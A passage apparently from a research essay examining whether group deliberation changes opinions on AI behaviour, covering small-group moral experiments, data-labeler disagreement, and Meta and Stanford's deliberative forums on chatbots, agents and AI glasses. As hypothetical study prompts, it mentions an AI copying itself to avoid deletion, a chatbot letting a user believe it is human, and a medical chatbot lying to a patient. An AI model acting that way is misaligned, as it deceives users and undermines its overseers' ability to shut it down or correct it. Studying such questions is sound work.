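| Story | Private, before | Group answer | Private, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
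| Smothered baby | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Abortion | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
| Deleted AI | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

The private ratings became more spread out on three of the four stories. The group answers varied less, but that is partly because each one combined three people's views and because groups that failed to agree gave no answer.

People can come to agree within their groups while the groups move further apart. For example, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 may settle on 9, while one that starts at 0, 1 and 10 may settle on 1. The group's average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41 percent of discussions, as group polarization theory predicts, and toward the middle in 43 percent. Moves toward the middle were larger on average (1.5 points versus 1.1).

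A high rate of agreement in small groups is therefore poor evidence that a public would converge on how AI should behave.

The story about the deleted program concerns how people should treat an AI. Its average private rating hardly changed. To study how an AI should act instead, researchers could reverse the story and ask whether the program may copy itself to another computer to avoid deletion.

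### Telling agreement from a change of mind

A group that must give a single answer can agree without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three people rate how acceptable it is for a chatbot to let a lonely user think it is human, and they answer 2, 3 and 8. They then have to submit one rating as a group, and they choose 3. The man who answered 8 may have heard a good argument, but he may also have wanted to finish or to avoid seeming callous.

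A private rating afterwards helps tell these apart. If he now gives 3 or 4, his own view has probably changed, but if he gives 8 again, he agreed only in public. This test also needs a control, either a separate group or his own ratings of questions his group did not discuss.

By this test, many people in Buenos Aires changed their minds. Among participants with extreme ratings, 45.5 percent changed them after discussion, compared with 12.8 percent of the students who had rated the stories twice without discussion. In groups that agreed, the outer members also moved toward each other. Navajas and colleagues predicted one outer member's final private rating from both outer members' initial ratings. The other's initial rating received about a third of the weight in groups that agreed and almost none in groups that failed to agree.

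The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the audience or the student group, and the students were younger, averaging about 20 years old. The researchers also did not control which groups reached agreement. People who are open to persuasion are more likely both to reach agreement and to change their private ratings, so agreement may not have caused the change. Participants may also have wanted their last answer to be consistent with the number they had just written down.

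People's confidence rose by 0.5 points on the 10-point scale when their group agreed and by 0.2 when it did not. The rise without agreement may have occurred because discussion clarified the disagreement, or because people became attached to positions they had spent two minutes defending. Participants were not asked for their reasons, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Whether a group's moral shift lasts

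Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, studied whether groups are more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit more people. In one of their stories, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it to save a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs. Philosophers call approval of such choices utilitarian, because utilitarianism judges actions by their total benefit.

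Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, sets out three explanations that predict different patterns of answers.

| Explanation | What happens in the group | Group answer | Later private ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue signaling | People defend moral rules in order to look trustworthy | Less utilitarian | Return to where they began |
| Social deliberation | People hear more arguments and reason more carefully | More utilitarian | Stay more utilitarian |
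| Stress reduction | Sharing the decision makes breaking a rule less upsetting | More utilitarian | Return to where they began |

In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five privately rated 16 stories from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of the stories, for up to three minutes each, and had to agree on a rating for each one. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 stories again. The eight stories that a group did not discuss served as its control.

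The group answers were more utilitarian than the earlier private ratings, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.4 times as high. Afterwards, private ratings returned to their original average, equally for discussed and undiscussed stories.

Groups also tended to follow their members' initial leanings. If most members had first leaned utilitarian on a story, the odds of a higher group rating were about five times as high. Keshmirian calls this normative conformity, because people accepted the group's answer without adopting it as their own.

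The second experiment, held online with 70 people in 15 groups, gives a less clear answer.

| | First private rating | Group answer | Second private rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

The group answer was again significantly higher than the first private ratings. But the second private ratings kept more than half of the increase (0.14 of 0.24) and did not differ significantly from either the first ratings or the group answer. Keshmirian describes this increase as short-lived too, but the data fit a lasting change about as well. This time the groups discussed every story, so there were no undiscussed stories for comparison.

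The average rating in the first experiment returned to its original level, but this does not show that each person went back to their first rating, because individual changes can cancel out. Keshmirian tested whether groups pushed their members in a lasting utilitarian direction, while Navajas and colleagues tested whether members influenced each other in any direction. Both studies can be right, but only the second gives direct evidence about convergence.

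### Why groups might accept more harm

Keshmirian favors the stress explanation, which was not among the predictions the researchers registered before the first experiment. In the second experiment, participants completed an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. They reported less anxiety after the group discussions than after the first private ratings, which fits the explanation. But they reported even less after the second private ratings. If low stress made people more utilitarian, those last ratings should have been the most utilitarian, but they were not. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the group carried over. Participants may also have found the unpleasant stories less upsetting the third time.

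Another study provides some evidence against the stress explanation. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate three reasons a person might approve of a harmful act for a greater benefit: giving more weight to consequences, giving less weight to moral norms, and being less reluctant to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but did not differ on the other two. If sharing responsibility made it easier to break a rule, groups should have given less weight to norms. The results fit better with the idea that people in a group notice more of what is at stake, though the model is based on people's answers and does not directly measure what they noticed.

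Which of these explanations is right matters in practice for AI. Suppose a panel decides that a medical chatbot may lie to a patient to get her to take a life-saving drug. If the members accepted the lie because they had considered the patient's survival more carefully, a developer would have some reason to follow their decision. If they accepted it because no single person felt responsible, the developer would do better to ask them again the next day.

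Results from other experiments are mixed on whether moral conformity changes private opinions. Keshmirian cites Cornwell and colleagues (2019), who found that people who went along with a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes too. In Rom and Conway (2018), which Keshmirian also cites, participants shifted their public answers toward what an observer favored but kept their private ones. An observer's approval gives people a reason to change what they say, while a majority may also make them wonder whether they are mistaken.

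Even a change in private judgment may come from following the majority, as Elster feared. To find out why people changed their views, researchers have to ask them for their reasons or control what they hear.

### Disagreements among people who label data

AI developers face these problems when they pay people to label data, for example to mark which comments are insulting so that a model can learn to recognize insults. When labelers disagree, developers often take the majority's answer. This treats the minority as mistaken, even when the comment is ambiguous or the labelers have different standards.

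Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had online workers discuss items they disagreed on in a relatively objective task and a more subjective one. Discussion could make the answers more accurate, but it did not resolve every disagreement. Whether workers resolved a disagreement depended on how much they disagreed at the start and why, and on the amount and quality of their discussion.

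Whether anyone can demonstrate an answer depends on why labelers disagree. If one labeler missed a word, another can point to it. If two labelers read the comment the same way but disagree about how harsh a joke must be to count as an insult, rereading it will not help. A developer can settle that disagreement by writing a rule, for instance that a joke counts as an insult when it targets a named person. The rule gives labelers the shared concepts that Laughlin and Ellis require, which moves the question toward the intellective end of the scale. Labelers can then agree on what the rule implies while still disagreeing about whether it is a good rule. Their agreement is evidence that the rule is clear, but only weak evidence that they now share a moral judgment.

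Developers also ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, and these choices can depend partly on taste. A labeler may reject an answer because it gives the wrong date, insults the user, or is longer than she likes. Discussion could correct a mistake about the date, and it might give someone a reason to reconsider whether the insult matters. But if she simply likes short answers, the others cannot show that she is wrong. If the group must choose one answer, she may give way, and the developer will record a shared preference that she does not have.

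None of these experiments gave the same groups a factual question, a moral question and a question of taste about the same AI system. In a direct test, researchers could ask groups whether users can tell a humanlike voice from a person's, whether a company may use the voice without disclosing that it is an AI's, and how pleasant it sounds. Each member would answer privately before and after the discussion, and half of the groups would have to agree on an answer to each question. If having to agree changed members' private answers about disclosure, but only their public answers about how pleasant the voice sounds, that would be good evidence that people treat the moral question as more than a matter of taste.

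## Meta's 2023 forum on chatbot behavior

Participants in Meta's October 2023 forum answered questions about facts, about what chatbots should do and, in one case, about something close to taste. Unlike the groups of three in Buenos Aires, they were not trying to agree on an answer. Organizers who use Stanford's online platform also do not ask people to convince one another, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

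According to Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), companies put "values" into AI models to guide them, and Meta held the forum because it wanted those values to reflect viewpoints from throughout society.

### Who took part

The main source for the results is the Stanford team's own report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third of them said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which received no briefing materials. Goyal and colleagues report that the assignment was random. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language, so the forum was effectively four deliberative polls with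 the same agenda.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Controls who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Proposals on which participants and controls differed at the start | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Proposals with a significant difference-in-differences | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 |

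The last two rows each cover 36 proposals per country. Of the people invited, 38.9 percent took part, and 73.8 percent of the controls finished, so random assignment does not guarantee that the two final groups were alike. The German groups evidently were not, since they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals and chance alone would produce about two such differences. For example, the German participants began 1.1 points more opposed than the controls to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. YouGov weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this does not remove differences in opinion.

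The quality of the discussion varied too. An observer from Democracy Technologies visited a few rooms and noticed long silences, because many participants did not realize they could end their 45-second turn early. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing while the observer was there, despite repeated prompts from the software.

The answers concern the chatbots of late 2023, when Meta's model was Llama 2. About 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, mostly for less than an hour a day. By the second questionnaire, that share had risen by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Some participants may therefore have changed their minds because they had tried a chatbot, not because of the discussion.

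### Thirty changes out of 144

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang and colleagues compared the change among participants with the change among controls for 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. They found 30 differences that were significant at the 5 percent level, where chance would produce about 7. Ten of the 30 were also significant at the 1 percent level, where chance would produce one or two. The forum therefore almost certainly changed some opinions.

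The 144 tests are not independent, however, because the same people rated all the proposals in a country and several proposals are nearly identical. If the Spanish control group happened to become warier of data collection that month, that would affect every Spanish result about data. Chance would still produce 7 significant results on average, but it could produce many more or none in any one experiment. Readers also cannot tell which of the 30 results are flukes.

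The effects were modest. Significant effects on the ratings ranged from 0.43 to 1.15 points on the 11-point scale. The forum may also have had many effects that were too small to detect with groups of this size.

For one of the 36 proposals, participants did not give a rating but chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, from four options ranging from "every time" to "unnecessary". The averages in the report match coding the options as 1 to 4 and "don't know" as 5. Two of the 30 significant results, in Spain and the United States, are changes in this average, which has no clear meaning.

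In 20 of the remaining 28 cases, deliberation pushed the average further in the direction it already leaned. Group polarization would produce this pattern, but so would good arguments for the more popular side. In five cases, deliberation pushed the average toward the middle. In the other three, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States began almost exactly in the middle on the same proposal and ended up opposed to it.

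### Two falls with different causes

That proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even if the user is not informed. Brazilian participants' average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the controls' rose by 0.09. The difference-in-differences is

−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15

The effect was largest in Brazil, where participants had started 0.67 points below the controls. If that gap had arisen because some of them happened to answer harshly the first time, their average should have risen, but it fell. The estimates for the other countries were also negative, at −0.60 in the United States, −0.49 in Spain and −0.46 in Germany, although the German estimate was not significant.

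A second proposal also concerned secrecy. It was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed. German participants' average fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a highly significant drop. But the German controls, who had discussed nothing, fell by 0.50, so the calculation gives

−0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19

The forum accounts for little of the fall in support among Germans. The news may have put them off such chatbots, or the first questionnaire may have made them think about the issue. Participants in all four countries became significantly more opposed to this proposal, but they moved significantly more than the controls only in Brazil. Without a control group, the forum would have appeared to increase opposition to secretly humanlike chatbots in all four countries.

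A measured effect can also come mostly from change in the control group. German participants rated using a chatbot to help with a human relationship, without the other person knowing, at 3.16 before the forum and 3.04 after. The control group's rating fell from 3.88 to 3.31, so the difference-in-differences is a significant 0.45 in favor of the practice. German opinion may have been turning against the practice, and the forum may have prevented this among participants. But the controls started well above the participants and moved closer to them, which could be due to chance in the first survey.

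These problems matter for the broadest question about human-likeness, which was whether chatbots should be designed to be humanlike. Chang and colleagues asked it without any condition about informing people, and their report has no control comparison for it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.64 | 5.59 | −0.05 |
| Germany | 5.20 | 4.77 | −0.43 |
| Spain | 4.80 | 5.57 | +0.78 |
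| United States | 5.09 | 4.91 | −0.19 |

The forum probably caused at least part of the Spanish rise, because Spanish participants also became more favorable to humanlike chatbots for informed users, by 0.70 points more than their controls. The German fall is harder to attribute to the forum, because German controls became less favorable to both of the humanlike proposals that they rated twice, by 0.50 and 0.25 points, and might have become less favorable to this one as well.

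According to the report, 16 percent of Spanish participants changed their minds on this question, a figure based on the rise in the share in favor from 37.7 to 53.7 percent. About half of that net rise matches a 7.9-point fall in opposition, and the rest matches falls in "don't know" and the middle answer. Some participants may have moved in the opposite direction, in which case more than 16 percent changed their minds.

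### Whether the user knows

Several proposals came in pairs that differed only in whether the person affected was informed or had agreed. The gap between the two ratings measures how much people think that condition matters. Before the forum, participants in Spain rated humanlike design 2.18 points higher when users were informed than when they were not. Afterwards the gap was 3.49 points, an increase of 1.31. It grew by 0.39 among controls, so deliberation accounts for about 0.9 points of the increase among participants.

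The same calculation for each pair, from the averages in the report, gives these effects of deliberation on the gap.

| Pair of proposals | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike design, user informed or not | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Use of past conversations, user informed or not | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Use of online activity, with permission or with no mention of it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
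| Help with a human relationship, other person informed or not | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Most of the numbers are positive, though some are small and nobody has tested their statistical significance. Discussion seems to have made people care more about whether users know what is happening, especially on the first two pairs. The Germans moved in the opposite direction on relationships between humans.

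A larger gap is more likely to reflect a judgment than a preference, because telling other users what a chatbot is does not make the chatbot more pleasant for someone who already knows. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants may have imagined being uninformed themselves and said what they would want in that case.

The pattern also resembles clarified disagreement. After deliberation, 79.3 percent of German participants opposed humanlike design for uninformed users, but they still disagreed about offering it to informed users, with 57.9 percent in favor and 26.2 percent opposed.

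Participants may have learned this distinction from the organizers, who wrote the paired proposals and listed arguments for and against each one. The briefing materials and experts could be the whole explanation, since the controls had neither. The wording of the questionnaire could be at most part of it, because the controls read the same pairs twice and their gaps usually grew less than the participants' did.

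### From "don't know" to a side

German participants considered a proposal that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. They formed opinions on it but came no closer to agreement.

| German participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| In the middle | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Favor | 25.7% | 37.2% |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 4.6% |

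Among Germans, support rose by 11.5 points while opposition stayed near 50 percent. The simplest explanation is that undecided people came to favor the proposal, although some supporters and opponents could also have switched sides in similar numbers, leaving the totals unchanged. Those who took a side became more evenly divided, with 34 percent in favor before deliberation and 42 percent afterwards.

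The average rating rose from 3.77 to 4.31, probably in part because some people who already had an opinion became more favorable. If the averages leave out "don't know" answers, people who formed an opinion during the forum could also have raised the average. They would account for the whole rise only if they rated the proposal about 9.7 out of 10 on average.

Deliberation seems to reduce "don't know" answers. Goyal and colleagues found that the share of these answers across the forum's opinion questions fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among participants and from 8.3 to 8.2 percent among controls. Their measures of spread and mixing exclude anyone who answered "don't know" in either survey, including the people whose views the forum helped to form.

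Before the forum, German participants gave inconsistent answers about two related proposals, which suggests that some of them did not yet have clear opinions. Half favored allowing users to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. Taken literally, this permits everything that the romance proposal permits, as long as it is legal, yet only a quarter favored the romance proposal. The word "romantic" probably put people off a freedom that they supported in general.

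Among German participants, the gap between the two average ratings fell from 2.15 to 1.05 points, as they became more permissive about romance and less permissive about use without limits. The gap among German controls also fell, from 1.28 to 1.02. Relative to controls, the participants' gap narrowed by 0.8 points in Germany and 0.4 in the United States, but widened by 0.3 in Brazil and about 0.2 in Spain. Even the German result is doubtful, because participants started with a much larger gap than controls and ended with about the same one. This test provides no consistent evidence that deliberation made people's views more coherent.

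### Which groups moved closer

The organizers announced in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that users and non-users of AI had begun to bridge their differences. The report's results mostly support this. In the United States, people who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than others to unrestricted use, including for romance, and the two groups generally moved toward each other. One exception was in Brazil, where non-users turned against letting chatbots give offensive answers to informed users and ended up significantly further from Brazilian chatbot users' views than before.

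Men and women in Brazil also moved apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike. Men's support rose from 59.9 to 62.7 and women's fell from 52.7 to 48.8, so the gap grew from 7.2 to 13.9. The report calls these figures percentages, but they cannot be the percentages in favor, because fewer than half of all Brazilian participants were. They match average ratings multiplied by ten, which means the gap grew from 0.7 to 1.4 points on the 11-point scale. Brazil's overall average on this question hardly changed because men and women moved in opposite directions.

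In Spain, by contrast, a 19-point gap between men and women on informed romantic use shrank to 12 points as women moved toward the men's position. Changes across age groups were also mixed. Older and younger Americans initially disagreed on almost everything, by 20 to 40 points on romance and on relationships with other humans, but moved slightly closer on most proposals. In Germany, people aged 18 to 24 became more favorable to offensive and humanlike chatbots, while older people became less favorable.

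The report includes no control figures for any of these groups, and some are tiny, such as the roughly 28 young Germans. With dozens of proposals and several ways of dividing the participants, some gaps would widen and others narrow by chance. The broad tendency of users and non-users to converge is more credible than a change in any single gap, though people's answers tend to drift toward the average when they take a survey twice.

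The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also fell by 0.31 points in the wider set of American polls that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, which covered 65 proposals, 34 of them from this forum. This change, too, was measured without a control group.

### Whether views moved toward consensus

Meta described the results more confidently than the report did. In the company's announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote that perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions, and "often toward consensus".

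The share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to have hallucinations rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent. This is the only 20.5-point change in the report, and it is a change in knowledge rather than perspective. No share for or against any rated proposal changed by more than about 16 points.

The share of participants in favor of using past conversations to improve responses, as long as people are informed, rose from 73.1 to 84.4 percent in Spain and from 67.2 to 74.5 percent in the United States, but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Broxmeyer also wrote that agreement with this proposal rose as a result of the deliberations, but only the Spanish rating increased significantly relative to the controls, and almost half of that effect came from a fall among the controls. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which the company updated in March 2026, calls the result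 an "overwhelming consensus". Between 74 and 84 percent of each country's participants favored the proposal by the end, but large majorities had already favored it before deliberating, so most of this agreement did not come from the forum.

The report does not show whether views moved toward consensus, because it gives averages and the shares for and against, but no standard deviations. Some of the shares suggest more agreement and others less. On using past conversations without informing the user, Brazilians went from a nearly even split (42 percent in favor and 43 percent opposed) to a majority against (30 percent in favor and 57 percent opposed). On romance with chatbots when the user is informed, Germans became more evenly split.

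The clearest convergence in the report was on how often a chatbot should identify itself. The share of participants choosing one of the two middle options, a reminder every few questions or a single notice at registration, rose after the forum from 69 to 88 percent in Spain, from 58 to 76 percent in the United States, from 74 to 84 percent in Germany and from 56 to 65 percent in Brazil. Most of those who moved to the middle options had wanted a reminder with every response, except in Brazil, where more had thought no notice was needed. Participants still disagreed about which of the two middle options was better. Again, there are no control figures for these shares.

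Two years later, Goyal and colleagues, including Lodewijk Gelauff and Ashish Goel, who had contributed to the original report, supplied the missing measure of spread. They found that participants' ratings converged on most questions, which supports Meta's statement, but the controls' ratings converged on nearly every question too. The forum still added to the convergence, since variance fell by more than 10 percent on 20 of the 44 questions among participants and on 6 among controls. People who began with extreme ratings also moved toward the average slightly more if they had deliberated.

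The forum's additional effect was small. If the standard deviation on a typical question was 3 points at the start, the median fall in variance among participants (9.3 percent) would reduce it to 2.86, and the median fall among controls (5.8 percent) would reduce it to 2.91. Meta could fairly have said that views usually became a little more alike, and that most of this change would have happened without the forum.

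These figures pool the four countries, so they could reflect countries moving closer together rather than people within each country doing so. The averages in the report allow a rough check. Across the 35 proposals with ratings, the average gap between the most and least favorable countries fell from 1.15 to 0.99 points among participants and rose from 0.89 to 0.94 among controls. The gap was larger among participants than controls at the start, but about the same at the end.

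Countries clearly converged on one proposal, that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organizations even when these conflict with local ones. At the start, Brazilians supported it most and Spaniards least. The Brazilian rating fell from 7.49 to 6.77 while the Spanish one rose from 5.97 to 6.28, and both changes were significant relative to the controls. Brazilians and Spaniards never met, so conformity cannot explain the convergence. They may have responded to the same arguments in the briefing materials, though with 35 proposals, one such case could also be due to chance.

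### Beliefs behind the ratings

After the forum, Germans, Spaniards and Americans did better on all four knowledge questions other than the one about hallucinations, and Brazilians did better on three of the four. Participants' empirical beliefs also changed. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3 to 69.0 percent in the United States and from 52.6 to 63.9 percent in Spain.

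Such beliefs might explain some changes in judgment. The share of Germans who thought that people would feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 31.3 to 38.9 percent, and Germans also became more accepting of informed romance. A person who opposed such relationships because he thought they did no good would have a reason to reconsider. But in Spain the share who believed this rose more, from 43.6 to 54.2 percent, while support for informed romance increased no more than it did among the controls. The belief alone is therefore not enough to change the judgment. Researchers could check whether the same Germans changed both their belief and their rating.

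The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped Meta run the forum and wrote its educational materials, analyzed the reasons participants gave in a sample of the discussions. One question was whether chatbots should favor local or international perspectives. Some participants wanted chatbots to use international sources for widely accepted matters such as human rights and add local views for nuance. Others asked who decides what counts as widely accepted. This dispute is about where a shared value applies, which is what we would expect if deliberation had clarified the disagreement. The team also found that Brazilian participants stressed local perspectives, which fits the fall in their rating of international perspectives.

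The discussions and the ratings do not always match. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that people in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. But in the ratings, Brazilians were the most accepting of informed romance among the four countries, at 4.70, although more of them opposed it than favored it. People who speak up about a subject may feel more strongly than those who only rate it.

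Researchers have not linked the arguments in this forum to the changes in opinion. Chang and colleagues left that analysis to later reports. Goyal and colleagues could not do it because the forum's discussions did not correspond neatly to its survey questions, so they used the American college poll instead.

### Preferences to Meta, judgments to Fishkin

James Fishkin described the results as the public's "considered judgments" about what AI should and should not be used for. Meta writes that the results helped it design chatbot memory in ways "consistent with user preferences". "Judgments" fits the wording of the proposals better than "preferences", since nearly all of them say what chatbots or users "should" do or be able to do.

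The general question about human-likeness asks whether chatbots "should" be humanlike, but participants may have answered with what they would like. Chang and colleagues themselves describe it as asking whether participants "would like" chatbots to be humanlike. The rise among Spanish participants on that question could therefore reflect a change in preferences, judgments or both.

The paired proposals come closest to separating preferences from judgments, because both proposals in a pair describe the same product and differ only in what someone else knows. The forum had no questions about what participants would like to use themselves, so it cannot show whether the people who turned against secret use of past conversations would also stop using a chatbot that did it.

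### What the sponsor decided

Meta chose the countries and paid for the forum. According to Democracy Technologies, the company's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with the Stanford team. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and Stanford ran the event, so there is little reason to suspect that Meta shaped the answers. Its influence came through the choice of questions. Participants could say how a chatbot should handle past conversations, but they considered no proposals on whether companies should offer chatbots as companions or whether a regulator should make these decisions.

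Meta also did not commit beforehand to acting on the results, and some participants seemed unsure why it was consulting them. The company now says that the forum led it to notify users about AI features, give them more control over personalization, and make the default manner of its AI agents more neutral. Outsiders cannot easily check what it would have done without the forum. Before the discussions began, large majorities already favored informing users and giving them control, so an ordinary survey would have supported most of the same choices.

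Sponsorship could also have affected the ratings less directly. A participant who comes to trust Meta after enjoying a weekend as its guest may be more willing to let a chatbot remember his conversations, even if he has heard no new argument for it. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir use the forum's control group to estimate whether participation changed people's trust in one another and in the sponsor. Comparing participants whose trust in Meta rose with those whose trust did not would help show how much of the change in the ratings came from the arguments.

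## Forums on AI agents and AI regulation, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 forum on chatbots, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a trip or making a payment. An agent's mistake can cost its user money. Agents also often deal with people who never chose to use them, so one user's preferences can quickly affect someone else. The lab also ran polls on AI glasses, which can record bystanders, and on a state law about algorithms that make decisions about people.

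| Date | Subject | Partners | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI agents | Meta | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| October 2025 | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | None named | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado |
| November 2025 | AI agents | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 in India and the United States |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | Meta | 319 in the United States |

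### Five countries on AI agents

In October 2024, participants considered how agents should offer proactive, personalized help, and how agents and users should interact. Each of the five countries deliberated separately, so the forum was in effect five polls of about 180 people each. Another 1,033 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating, according to Chang and colleagues' report on the forum.

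Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarizes participants' views on nineteen proposals, some of which are mostly about what people want for themselves. Participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have it remember by default or ask them only once. They also liked agents that ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

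Other proposals set rules for everyone. Participants thought agents should be open about the tasks they complete and tell users when they are picking up emotional cues and responding in a humanlike way. They found an agent's help with a real-life relationship more acceptable if the other person knew about it. Stanford's researchers did not divide the proposals into preferences and judgments, and some fit both. A user may want to know that an agent is reading her mood because she dislikes being watched, or she may think companies owe everyone this information.

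Two accounts of the result on memory show how easily preferences and judgments can blur. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations "as long as" the agents are transparent and users have control. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, says "especially if" instead. Under Meta's wording, people would withdraw their support without transparency and user control, which suggests a judgment about what is acceptable. Under Stanford's, they would still support memory but like it less, which suggests a preference for a better product.

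Participants' beliefs changed too. After deliberating, fewer agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI or that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and help people become more creative. In 2023, by contrast, German and Spanish participants became more likely to think that chatbots relieve loneliness. Deliberation evidently does not always shift this belief in the same direction, although the countries, briefing materials and technology had also changed.

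People who no longer think proactive agents are intrusive may welcome unprompted suggestions without caring any less about privacy. But, as in 2023, participants also used AI more after the forum, and this use may itself have changed some of their beliefs. In Turkey, the share who used AI rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared how participants in several forums answered three questions about whether AI has positive effects on their lives. In 2024, after the same program of briefing and discussion, the share who thought so rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in Nigeria, Turkey, India and Saudi Arabia, but by only 1.1 points in South Africa, from 62.7 to 63.8 percent.

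In the United States, the share of participants who were positive about AI rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent during the 2023 forum and from 38.2 to 47.2 percent during the 2025 wearables forum. The 2025 participants were less positive after deliberating than the 2023 participants were beforehand. If the two samples are comparable, the share before deliberation fell by 11.6 points in two years, more than the 9 points it gained during the 2025 forum. These figures are not adjusted for changes in the control groups.

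### Which tasks people would hand over

In the November 2025 industry-wide forum, participants considered both a civic question about how people should use agents and a customer question about where users see the most value in them.

Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were open to these riskier uses if the agent came with safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before it finalizes an action. They also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, provided these agents ask about local norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently prioritized knowing when they are dealing with an agent.

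Both summaries describe the opinions participants ended with. Neither gives figures for how far those opinions had moved, how much participants disagreed, or how a control group answered. The openness to risky tasks may therefore not be a change of mind. From the start, a participant could score an agent that pays bills on its own 2 and one that prepares the payments for her to approve 8. If the first questionnaire covered only the unsupervised agent, she would appear to have become more permissive when somebody mentioned approval.

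It is also unclear whether participants who were cautious about AI agents in medicine and finance just wouldn't use them themselves, or thought nobody should be able to buy them. Organizers could find out by asking whether someone who wants such an agent and understands the risk should be free to have one.

Disclosure is easier to classify because it often protects someone other than the user. For example, a restaurant worker who takes a booking from a customer's agent did not choose the agent and cannot change its settings.

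Some questions are plainly about what people want. Participants in a national deliberative poll in India began by saying how excited they were about different uses of AI. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that they were highly excited about using it to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction.

### The same question without a discussion

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, asked more than a thousand people around the world about AI agents in a round of its Global Dialogues surveys. These respondents did not go through the industry-wide forum's briefing, small-group discussion and expert panels. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings such as money and medicine, even if this made them slower. Among people who use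 AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a human to step in when AI makes a mistake.

So people who had not deliberated in this way wanted much the same safeguard as people who had, most likely because most participants in the industry-wide forum already wanted final approval when they arrived. The discussion may still have taught them why others wanted it or when it would be a nuisance.

The comparison cannot replace a control group, because the two projects recruited different people and asked different questions. They were also not independent, because the Collective Intelligence Project developed its round in close partnership with the forum, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, and its findings were used in preparing the forum. If both projects presented the choice as one between convenience and control, that framing could partly explain any similarity in their answers.

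Support for asking permission also depends on the alternatives. In the wearables forum, only 46 percent of participants ended up in favor of AI glasses that decide what to record but interrupt the wearer to ask first, while 86 percent favored glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to. Asking first is more appealing when the alternative is an agent that spends money on its own than when it is a device that acts only on command. The stakes also differed, since an unwanted video usually does less harm than a bad investment.

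### Wants, rules and beliefs about AI glasses

Participants in the wearables forum considered both how their own glasses should work and what rules should apply to everyone's. Their answers allow a closer comparison of preferences and judgments than the answers about agents do. The table sorts some of the results into these two categories, which the lab did not do itself.

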